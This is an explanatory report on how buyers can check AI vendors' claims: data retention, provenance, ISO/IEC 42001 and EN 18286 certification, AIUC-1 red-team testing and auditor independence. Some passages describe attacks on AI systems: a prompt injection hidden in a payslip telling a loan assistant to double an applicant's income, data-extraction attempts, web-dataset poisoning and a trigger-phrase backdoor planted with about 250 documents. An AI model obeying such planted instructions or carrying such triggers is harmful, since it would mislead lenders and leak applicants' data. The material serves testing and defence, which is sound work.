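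Subprocessors are the outside companies that a vendor uses to handle customers' data. EU privacy law requires the vendor to get the customer's authorisation to use them. If the customer has given general permission, the vendor must still tell it about changes and give it a chance to object. A bank that asks only about the companies that run the model would miss suppliers such as Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for API customers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, including names and email addresses but no prompts or outputs.

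### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can prevent a vendor from deleting data that it intends to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and it and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

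The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use. It did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and university versions or API customers with zero-retention agreements. A small clinic on the Team plan was therefore covered. A bank with no OpenAI account could also have been affected if its application vendor sent loan files through the API under standard terms.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. The exempt customers were better protected because of the terms they had bought. Zero retention protected them most, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Contracts usually allow disclosure or retention that the law requires. A bank can't use a contract to exempt itself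 from such an order, but it can ask the vendor to notify it promptly where the law allows.

### What an outsider can check

| Vendor's claim | Evidence a buyer can get | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had the right to use its training data | Licences and invoices, checked against the original owners' terms | That the list of data is complete |
| Nobody trains on the customer's data | Contract terms, and an auditor's review of who can move data to training systems | That no copy reached training by another route |
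| The vendor deletes data after 30 days | An auditor's test of the deletion process on sample files | That backups and subprocessors' copies are gone too |
| The vendor keeps nothing | The signed agreement, account settings and an auditor's inspection | That every feature in use follows the settings |
| Data stays in the EU | Service settings, and records of where the servers are | That support staff elsewhere have no access |

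A bank could try to test the no-training promise. It might invent an applicant with an odd name and reference number, include her in a test file sent to the vendor, and check a year later whether a new model can complete the number. If it could, the bank would have strong evidence of a breach. If it couldn't, the bank would learn little, because models rarely memorise text that they saw only once. There are also statistical tests of whether a model trained on a given text, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that they mostly did little better than guessing.

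Outsiders can fully check a list of training data only if they have the data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for *The Herd* or for a bank's documents. Commercial developers are unlikely to follow, because publishing their data would reveal their methods to rivals and expose their sources to lawsuits. They could instead let an auditor compare purchase records with the training files, which would allow a much fuller check than a public summary does.

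### Hazardous and poisoned data

Some of the same records can help make a model safer, because a developer that knows what is in its training data can remove material that would teach the model to help with biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out such material before training models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and left their performance on unrelated tasks about the same. The models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering would be weaker protection for a system that can search the web.

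Provenance records can also limit data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text or images to change how a model behaves. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after someone compiles the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a popular image dataset. A developer can block this attack by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when compiling the list and rejecting files that no longer match.

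A fingerprint doesn't help if the text was malicious from the start, and an attacker may not need much of it. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on data that included poisoned documents, which made the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough, even for a model with 13 billion weights whose training data was mostly clean. No ordinary licence review would find 250 bad pages among hundreds of millions. But once someone had discovered the trigger, good lineage records could help the developer trace the pages to their source and identify other models trained on data from that source.

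The origin of data can matter even when its content looks harmless. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, so a reviewer could have identified the risk from a record of which model generated the data, but not from reading the data itself.

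Models also learn by trial and error, for example by attempting programming tasks and receiving a score. A model could get better at breaking into computers this way without training on any hazardous documents. Someone would have to test the model to find out, because a buyer or regulator couldn't learn this from even a complete provenance record with a valid licence for every file.

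## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

Vendors have to keep data licences, test results and other records up to date, but buyers can rarely see whether they do. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, appeared in December 2023, and many large vendors have since been certified. CEPA, a think tank, calls the standard AI's first global trust mark. A certificate is decent evidence that a company has a process for finding and reducing AI risks and that its staff follow it. It is much weaker evidence of how well the company's AI works or how dangerous it is.

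### The standard, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control a kind of risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that the standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company already certified to either one can reuse some of its procedures.

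The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, broke down into 159 audit questions. If the vendor of the loan-file assistant wanted a certificate, it would have to do roughly this:

| Clause | Subject | What the vendor would do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Decide which products, offices and activities the system covers |
| 5 | Leadership | Have senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
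| 6 | Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and set objectives |
| 7 | Support | Provide money, trained staff and current documents |
| 8 | Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments when the product changes |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have senior managers review the findings |
| 10 | Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

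Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. For the risk assessment, the vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists what could go wrong, such as the assistant misreading a tax return. It estimates how likely and how serious each problem is and compares the result with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the vendor has to treat it, perhaps by requiring the loan officer to open the original page before accepting a figure.

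The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, including the applicant who loses a mortgage because of a misread tax return. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to do it. Because the assessment covers society, a frontier developer could use it to examine whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer would decide how to test for this and what result would stop a release.

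Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Companies don't have to apply every control but, as Mohandas explains in a guide to the controls, they must write a statement of applicability that justifies each one they include or leave out.

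The loan-assistant vendor might reasonably leave out a control on acquiring training data because it rents its language model and trains nothing itself. The bank would then learn nothing about the training data from the vendor's certificate and would have to ask the model's developer. Because vendors can leave out controls in this way, the statement of applicability is worth requesting along with the certificate, which is usually only a page or two long.

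### How a company gets the certificate

The vendor chooses and pays a certification body, which audits it in two stages. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, an audit firm's guide, describes stage 1 as a review of the management system's design. The auditors read the vendor's documents, check which AI systems are in scope, and confirm that the vendor has done its risk and impact assessments, an internal audit and a management review. In stage 2, they look for evidence that people follow the documents. For example, they might pick three recent changes to the loan-file assistant and ask for the test results and approver's name for each.

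If the vendor fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. One missing training record would probably be a minor nonconformity. Never having done an impact assessment would be a major one, because it casts doubt on whether the management system works. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, the certification body has to verify that the vendor has corrected any major nonconformity before it issues the certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

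The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, the first within 12 months, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew. Auditors examine samples, and the vendor can change its system between visits. If the loan-assistant vendor switches to a new language model a month after the audit, its certificate stays valid, and eleven months could pass before an auditor asks how the vendor tested the new model.

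### Who checks the certifiers

Private firms inspect companies and issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and national accreditation bodies assess whether those firms are competent. ISO, which publishes the standard jointly with its sister organisation IEC, does neither. The American accreditor, ANAB, accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, Schellman, in 2024. Its British counterpart, UKAS, accredited its first, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. Accreditors recognise each other's work through an international agreement, so a European bank can generally rely on a certificate from an American firm.

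Firms that aren't accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 can sell certificates too. Linford & Company advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 service but discloses on the same page that it isn't accredited for that standard, so any certificate it issued would be unaccredited. The firm is accredited for ISO/IEC 27001, so a buyer who saw an accreditor's name on its website could easily assume that the accreditation covered ISO/IEC 42001 as well. A buyer should check which standard the accreditation covers.

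At first, certifiers worked under general rules for auditing any management system. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. They cover conflicts of interest, what auditors must know about AI, how to define a certificate's scope and how to calculate the time an audit needs, and they include a template for the certificate. ISO (2025) says the rules are needed because auditors must have specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency.

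The rule on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 may matter most, because certifiers compete on price and can cut it most easily by spending fewer days on the audit. But AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft all announced their first certificates before that standard existed. A buyer shown an early certificate could ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new rules.

### What the large vendors' certificates cover

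Companies often announce that they are certified, but a certificate applies only to the activities in its scope. Six large vendors differ a good deal in how precisely their public statements describe that scope.

| Company | Stated scope | Certifier | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | November 2024 |
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system", with no products named | Schellman | January 2025 |
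| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; later Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Not named | March 2025 |
| IBM | The management system for Granite language models | Schellman | 2025 |
| Google | Parts of its AI operations, according to CEPA | Not named | Not given |
| OpenAI | No certificate on its own compliance list of July 2026 | None | None |

Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the Granite language models, so a bank shouldn't assume that it covers IBM's other AI products. The audit took less than three months and found no nonconformities.

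Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed the audit in November 2025 without findings. In both cases the auditors found no breach of the standard in what they examined. They would not have measured a product's error rate, such as how often Amazon Textract misreads a payslip.

Anthropic (2025) didn't list any products in its announcement but put the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for buyers' security checks. A hospital should read the certificate's scope there before relying on it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) names the two products that Microsoft had certified first.

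It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. CEPA counts it among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, with no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have been certified since, but a bank shouldn't record it as certified until the bank has seen the certificate.

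Scope gets more complicated when one company sells another's model. Microsoft's certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models covers a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. The certificate gives a bank that uses one of those models through Azure some evidence about how Microsoft manages the service, but Microsoft's auditors had no reason to examine how OpenAI trained the model.

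Vendors also disagree about how much of a certificate passes to customers. *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026) says that customers who use Oracle's certified services "inherit key elements" of Oracle's management system. AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, warns that customers aren't certified by association, although AWS's certificate may make their own certification easier.

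A risk officer who receives a certificate should check that the scope names the exact product, read the exclusions in the statement of applicability, look up the certifier's accreditation and confirm that the last surveillance audit took place. She should also check which activities the scope covers, because a certificate, like a SOC 2 report, may leave out models that the developer is still training.

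### Two vendors, one standard

Even the best certificate is limited in what it can prove, because the company sets its own risk criteria. Suppose two vendors sell loan-file assistants. One decides that misreading 5% of self-employed applicants' returns is acceptable because a loan officer checks every file. The other sets its limit at 0.5%. Both document their reasons, test against their limits and have a senior manager approve the result, so both could be certified. If each product made as many errors as its limit allows, a bank with 80 self-employed applicants a month could expect about four wrong income figures a month from the first and about five a year from the second.

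An auditor can object if a vendor ignores its own criteria or sets them without a sensible process, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to enforce. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a late draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework. It matched the clauses on risk assessment and treatment to a practice in which the organisation's own risk tolerance determines how much risk management it needs. A certificate is therefore compatible with IBM's rule for releasing Granite models, which a model could pass despite a very bad score in one of seven risk categories.

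Many people who work with the standard acknowledge this limit. Linford & Company tells potential clients that certification doesn't endorse any AI system or model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also distinguish an audited process from a system that is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing the technical properties of individual AI systems. Some newer commercial schemes, such as AIUC-1, also include tests of the product.

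A company can also meet a requirement with weak practices. Surve and colleagues scored an imaginary operator of autonomous vehicles, first on whether it met each requirement and then on how thoroughly. It met about 90% of the requirements they assessed, but only about a third of those practices reached their threshold for high assurance. These figures don't describe real vendors, but an ordinary audit would have recorded both the weak and the strong practices as conforming. There were several safety incidents at certified developers in 2026, but for the same reason, an incident doesn't by itself show that the auditors made a mistake.

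The certificate is still worth having, because a lot of harm comes from known problems that nobody was responsible for fixing, and a management system is a reasonable remedy for those. Suppose a bank reports that the assistant has misread a batch of tax returns. An uncertified vendor might fix those files and do nothing more. A certified vendor has to record the failure, look for its cause, check whether the same fault could occur elsewhere and later confirm that the correction worked. It also has to know who is responsible for these steps. At the next surveillance audit, an outside auditor can ask to see the record.

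Buyers also get a common baseline. A small bank can ask five vendors for the same certificate and spend its limited time on questions the certificate doesn't cover. The standard can also help vendors. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks when it was hard for laws to keep up. Small vendors, however, may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so a bank that insists on a certificate could exclude a careful start-up in favour of a larger company with a worse product.

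### What happened with older standards

Nobody yet knows whether certified companies have safer AI. Accredited certification began only in 2024, and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin. But companies have used the ISO standards for quality (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001) for decades, and researchers have studied how those companies fared.

The main difficulty is that well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates. Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002) compared 400 certified Spanish companies with 400 uncertified ones. The certified companies were more profitable, but they had been before certification too, and the study found no evidence that certification had improved their results. Such a certificate would still help a buyer identify a well-run company, but a regulator who required every company to get one would be unlikely to improve their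 results.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) found more benefit from ISO 9001. It compared Californian employers that had adopted the standard with others that closely resembled them, nearly 1,000 in total. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. The weak result on injuries is unsurprising because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, but it suggests that better general management doesn't automatically make a workplace much safer.

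The results for ISO 14001 are more relevant, since pollution mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the standard improved their compliance with air pollution law. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities with the same certificate differed in how seriously they applied ISO 14001 day to day, and that those that applied it well had better environmental performance than those that applied it poorly.

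These studies suggest that a management system can produce modest improvements if the company is serious about using it, but they are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A factory emits pollution every day, regulators measure it, and managers can see whether a new procedure reduces it. A developer that has never had a catastrophe gets no such feedback on whether its precautions would prevent one, and researchers couldn't compare catastrophe rates between certified and uncertified developers.

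### The European standard for high-risk AI

The EU has written a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't match its law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk uses include evaluating a person's creditworthiness, so the Act could apply to the loan-file assistant, although the vendor might argue that its product is exempt because it only prepares the file. AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval are also high-risk.

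According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with this duty. For example, Article 17 calls for a strategy for complying with the Act, which BSI (2026) found in neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 also calls for design checks and testing of each AI system. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the draft European standard, explains that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act. This gives a vendor less freedom to decide which risks matter, because the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

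The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the resulting standard, EN 18286, in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when a Commission decision recognising it took effect, according to the technology regulation database Digital Policy Alert.

That recognition gives a vendor that follows EN 18286 a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must treat the vendor as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A vendor may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no such presumption. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for customers and EN 18286 for regulators.

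The presumption from EN 18286 is also limited to quality management. The Commission requested separate standards on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and other subjects, and these were still in development in October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. A vendor that follows EN 18286 would still have to show by other means that its assistant reads tax returns accurately enough.

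CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the start date for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Before December 2027, a European bank can ask a vendor whether it follows EN 18286, but Article 17 will not require the vendor to have a quality management system.

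Harmonised standards can shift the burden of proof in this way, so it matters who writes them. Experts from industry, research and civil society take part in the European committee, and the Commission sends observers. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to be more open about the process.

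EN 18286 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and training a very capable model doesn't by itself make a frontier developer one of them. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and by October the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It points developers instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

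## Do product tests and paid auditors give better evidence?

A vendor can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate although nobody outside the company has ever tried to make its product fail. Some newer certificates add that step. One of them is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, according to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

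### How an agent gets certified

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. These requirements contain 130 controls. Half of the controls are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent does, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified voice company ElevenLabs.

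If the vendor of the loan-file assistant applies, it first decides which product to put forward. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help to fix them (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). Next, AIUC attacks the live product. A tester might hide a line in a payslip telling the model to double the applicant's income, or try to get the assistant to reveal another applicant's tax return. Finally, an audit firm examines the vendor's policies, records and controls. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

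Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC approved for this work, says it collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. But Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. A buyer might want to know which account is right, because AIUC has a bigger stake in the result than an ordinary certifier.

The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. If the loan-assistant vendor switches to a new language model a month after its audit, AIUC's testers should test the new model within about two months, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 auditors might not ask about it for 11 months. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results.

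Certification can also lead to insurance. In February 2026, ElevenLabs received a policy that covers financial losses from its agents' hallucinations and from data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Kvist told Goldman that safer agents could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

### What 5,835 tests can show

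ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. UiPath (2026) reports more than 2,000 scenarios for a group of products, including one that extracts data from documents, which is close to what the loan-file assistant does. Neither company gives the number of failures. ElevenLabs could report the same total if 58 of its tests had failed, a failure rate of about 1%.

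A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. The bank validator's calculation with 300 loan files works for any number of independent tests. After n tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. So if ElevenLabs's agents had passed all 5,835 tests, a buyer could be 95% confident that they fail fewer than about one in 1,900 such tests.

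The bound on the failure rate is looser for any particular danger. If the tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have had about 417, and a perfect score would only put its failure rate below about 0.7%. A bank that cares mostly about leaks of customer data should use the 0.7% figure. For UiPath, 2,000 passes would give a bound of 0.15% for the whole group of products and a looser one for the document product alone.

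Tests are also rarely independent. Suppose the 5,835 tests were 100 basic attacks, each reworded about 58 times, and an agent that resists one wording nearly always resists the others. The buyer would then have evidence closer to that from 100 tests, and the bound would rise to about 3%. Neither ElevenLabs nor UiPath explains how many distinct attacks its total contains. Rerunning old tests can also mislead buyers, because a vendor that has fixed each failure can pass them even if its system is no better at handling new ones.

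The rule of three also assumes that the future resembles the tests. Schellman says AIUC bases its scenarios on real incidents, so they won't include a new kind of attack until somebody has used it. Attackers also keep trying and share what works, rather than picking their methods at random. If the true failure rate were at the bound, someone who made another 5,835 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

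The failure rate might be much lower in ordinary use, since most callers aren't trying to break the voice agent. But it might be higher for problems the testers didn't consider. For example, a voice agent could resist every attack and still mishear account numbers from callers with strong accents.

A buyer can learn more from these tests by asking for the audit report. According to Limebear, certified companies receive a full breakdown of their results. The buyer should look for the failures in each category, how serious they were, how many distinct attacks the testers used and which model version they attacked. These details are more useful than the number of tests, which mostly measures how much effort went into looking for problems.

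### SOC 2, HITRUST and AIUC-1 compared

Hospitals often ask vendors for certification from HITRUST, a private company that started in health care security. In late 2024 HITRUST introduced an AI security certification, which supplements one of its general security assessments with up to 44 controls for threats such as poisoned training data and malicious prompts. An outside assessor checks the controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing the certificate. Unlike a SOC 2 report, this review gives the buyer some protection against a careless assessor.

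| | SOC 2 | HITRUST AI certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | A company's security controls | Security controls around an AI system | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it |
| Who examines it | An accounting firm | An assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | AIUC tests the agent, and an audit firm reviews the evidence |
| Does the examiner try to make the AI fail? | Not normally | Not as the main method | Yes, every quarter |
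| Does it measure the quality of the AI's ordinary work? | Rarely | No | Partly, through tests for made-up statements |

AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing the concerns of the hospital with the AI note writer, though a test for made-up statements could still miss a note that leaves out the word "no".

AIUC-1 also mentions catastrophic harm, which is unusual for a commercial certificate. The two requirements in its society group cover cyberattacks and "catastrophic system misuse". According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, both require the company to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this group and in the safety group. The loan-assistant vendor could perhaps meet the requirement by describing the safeguards the model's developer built, without anyone testing whether they work.

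### Can AIUC mark its own customers' work?

Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor also chooses its auditor from those that AIUC has approved. By contrast, national accreditation bodies assess the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

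Zeltser credits the security commentator Zack Korman with arguing that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that certifies more agents can sell more insurance. A strict tester could lose customers to a rival certificate. AIUC also tests safeguards that its own staff helped the customer repair, so a bad result might reflect poorly on their advice. Zeltser considers the credit rating industry the closest precedent. Companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

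AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. This is a better answer than most auditors could give, since an insurer may have to pay when an agent it approved leaks data, while an accountant who signs a lenient SOC 2 report usually loses nothing when the client is breached.

How good this answer is depends on who pays for losses. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, according to TBPN Digest, so much of the loss may fall on them. If AIUC mainly earned fees and commissions, it would lose future business and its partners' trust over a bad certificate, but little of its own capital. A policy that covers only hallucinations and data leaks also gives nobody a financial reason to test hard for anything else, and many ordinary insurers now exclude AI risks altogether.

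Kvist has compared AIUC to the independent bodies that crash-test cars. The best-known in the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is funded by insurers and usually buys cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't choose a specially prepared one. Makers of AI agents, however, choose which product to submit. ElevenLabs and UiPath also helped write AIUC-1. Their knowledge of how agents fail was a good reason to include them, but when companies help write the standard that certifies them, it is likely to be one they can pass.

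LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* extends this reasoning to proposals that governments license private bodies to certify frontier developers. It opposes letting developers choose their own auditors and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the people who judge the risk have money at stake.

### The Delve allegations

Customers pay for most other compliance reports too, and a 2026 scandal drew attention to what might go wrong. Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT dropouts in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other security reviews. Investors had valued it at $300 million.

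In March, an anonymous author claiming to be a former client accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Some customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to other platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

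Delve's founders deny the accusations and have called them a "coordinated smear campaign". Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed outside auditors, not Delve, issue the audit reports, and that customers can use their own auditors. It attributes the similar wording in different customers' reports to standard templates, and describes the ready-made board minutes Delve supplied as drafts for customers to correct. The press coverage repeats the allegations but doesn't establish that they are true.

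Even by Delve's own account, customers get a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, which might make a buyer uncomfortable. Some early drafting is normal, since a SOC 2 report includes the company's own description of its system. The danger is that an auditor who starts with a report that looks finished, and who gets a steady supply of clients through the same platform, has little reason to change it.

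The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 criteria, had similar worries about the wider market. In February, before the accusations appeared, its magazine warned about "fast and easy" reports. An AICPA vice president says in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some accounting firms were relying too heavily on outside platforms. One warning sign is a firm using identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients.

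Accounting firms inspect each other's work through peer review. In May, the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 job often isn't enough. Where the risk seems high, they may compare about five from different partners. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early on, from June. These steps should make copied reports easier to catch, although an accounting firm generally chooses and pays its peer reviewer as well.

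The bank's risk officer can do a little of this herself. She can look up the accounting firm's licence and peer review record, and compare the firm's reports on several vendors if she has them. If the description of a vendor's system would fit any software company, she should ask what the auditor tested.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plant

Scandals are weak evidence of how much it matters who pays an auditor, because nobody sees what the same auditor would have reported under a different arrangement. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes close to showing this. Certain industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

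*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, at 473 plants. About half, picked at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants.

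Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

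This is much stronger evidence than the studies of ISO certificates, because chance decided which plants got the new system. But the researchers changed several things together, so a regulator can't tell from the experiment whether assigning auditors at random would work without the repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions that have a legal limit, and a second team measuring the same chimney should get about the same answer. But two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a vendor's impact assessment is thorough.

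The method would suit AIUC's technical tests better. Vendors could pay into a common fund that assigned the testers, and a second team could rerun a sample of the attacks on the same snapshot of the model. Vendors that expected bad results would have little reason to join, so somebody with power over the market would have to require them to. The FDIC is planning an organisation with trade groups to help certify bank vendors. That organisation could assign auditors this way if banks agreed to accept only its certificates.

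### A trial run of third-party assurance

Independent assessors still need a procedure to follow. Kim and colleagues designed one and tried it on two real systems. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and test results. She then grades each stage of the work, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". She grades process and results separately, so a team can't hide a poor tool by showing that it followed every procedure.

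The assessor can say, as the overall grade, that they didn't get enough access to judge. Commercial certificates would be better with this option too, because a bank would learn a good deal from seeing that grade on a report about its loan-file assistant.

In one trial, the researchers assessed a large company's tool for tagging business documents and interviewed four employees. In the other, they assessed a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and conducted seven interviews. They also showed the procedure to six experts, half of them from large financial companies. The researchers report early signs that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that timing matters. The first tool had already been shut down when they assessed it, so their advice could not improve it.

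Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is thin. The people who designed the procedure also ran both trials, and the experts judged it after a ten-minute presentation. To find out whether such assessments improve AI systems, researchers would need to follow many organisations for years and compare them with others that had no assessment. The two trials also left out a group the procedure is supposed to include. The researchers interviewed managers, developers and staff who used the housing tool, but nobody waiting for a home.

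## Who pays when the AI system causes a loss?

A well-tested product can still fail, and the bank's contract then determines how much of the loss the vendor will share. Under most vendors' standard contracts, the vendor doesn't promise that the output is accurate, excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, and caps its liability for other losses at the past 12 months' fees. It does promise to defend the customer against certain lawsuits, nearly always ones about intellectual property.

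### The usual contract

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise turns out to be false. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force in November 2026, customers get the service "as is", with no warranty that its output is accurate or complete. They must judge whether the output suits their purpose and warn their own users not to rely on its factual statements without checking them.

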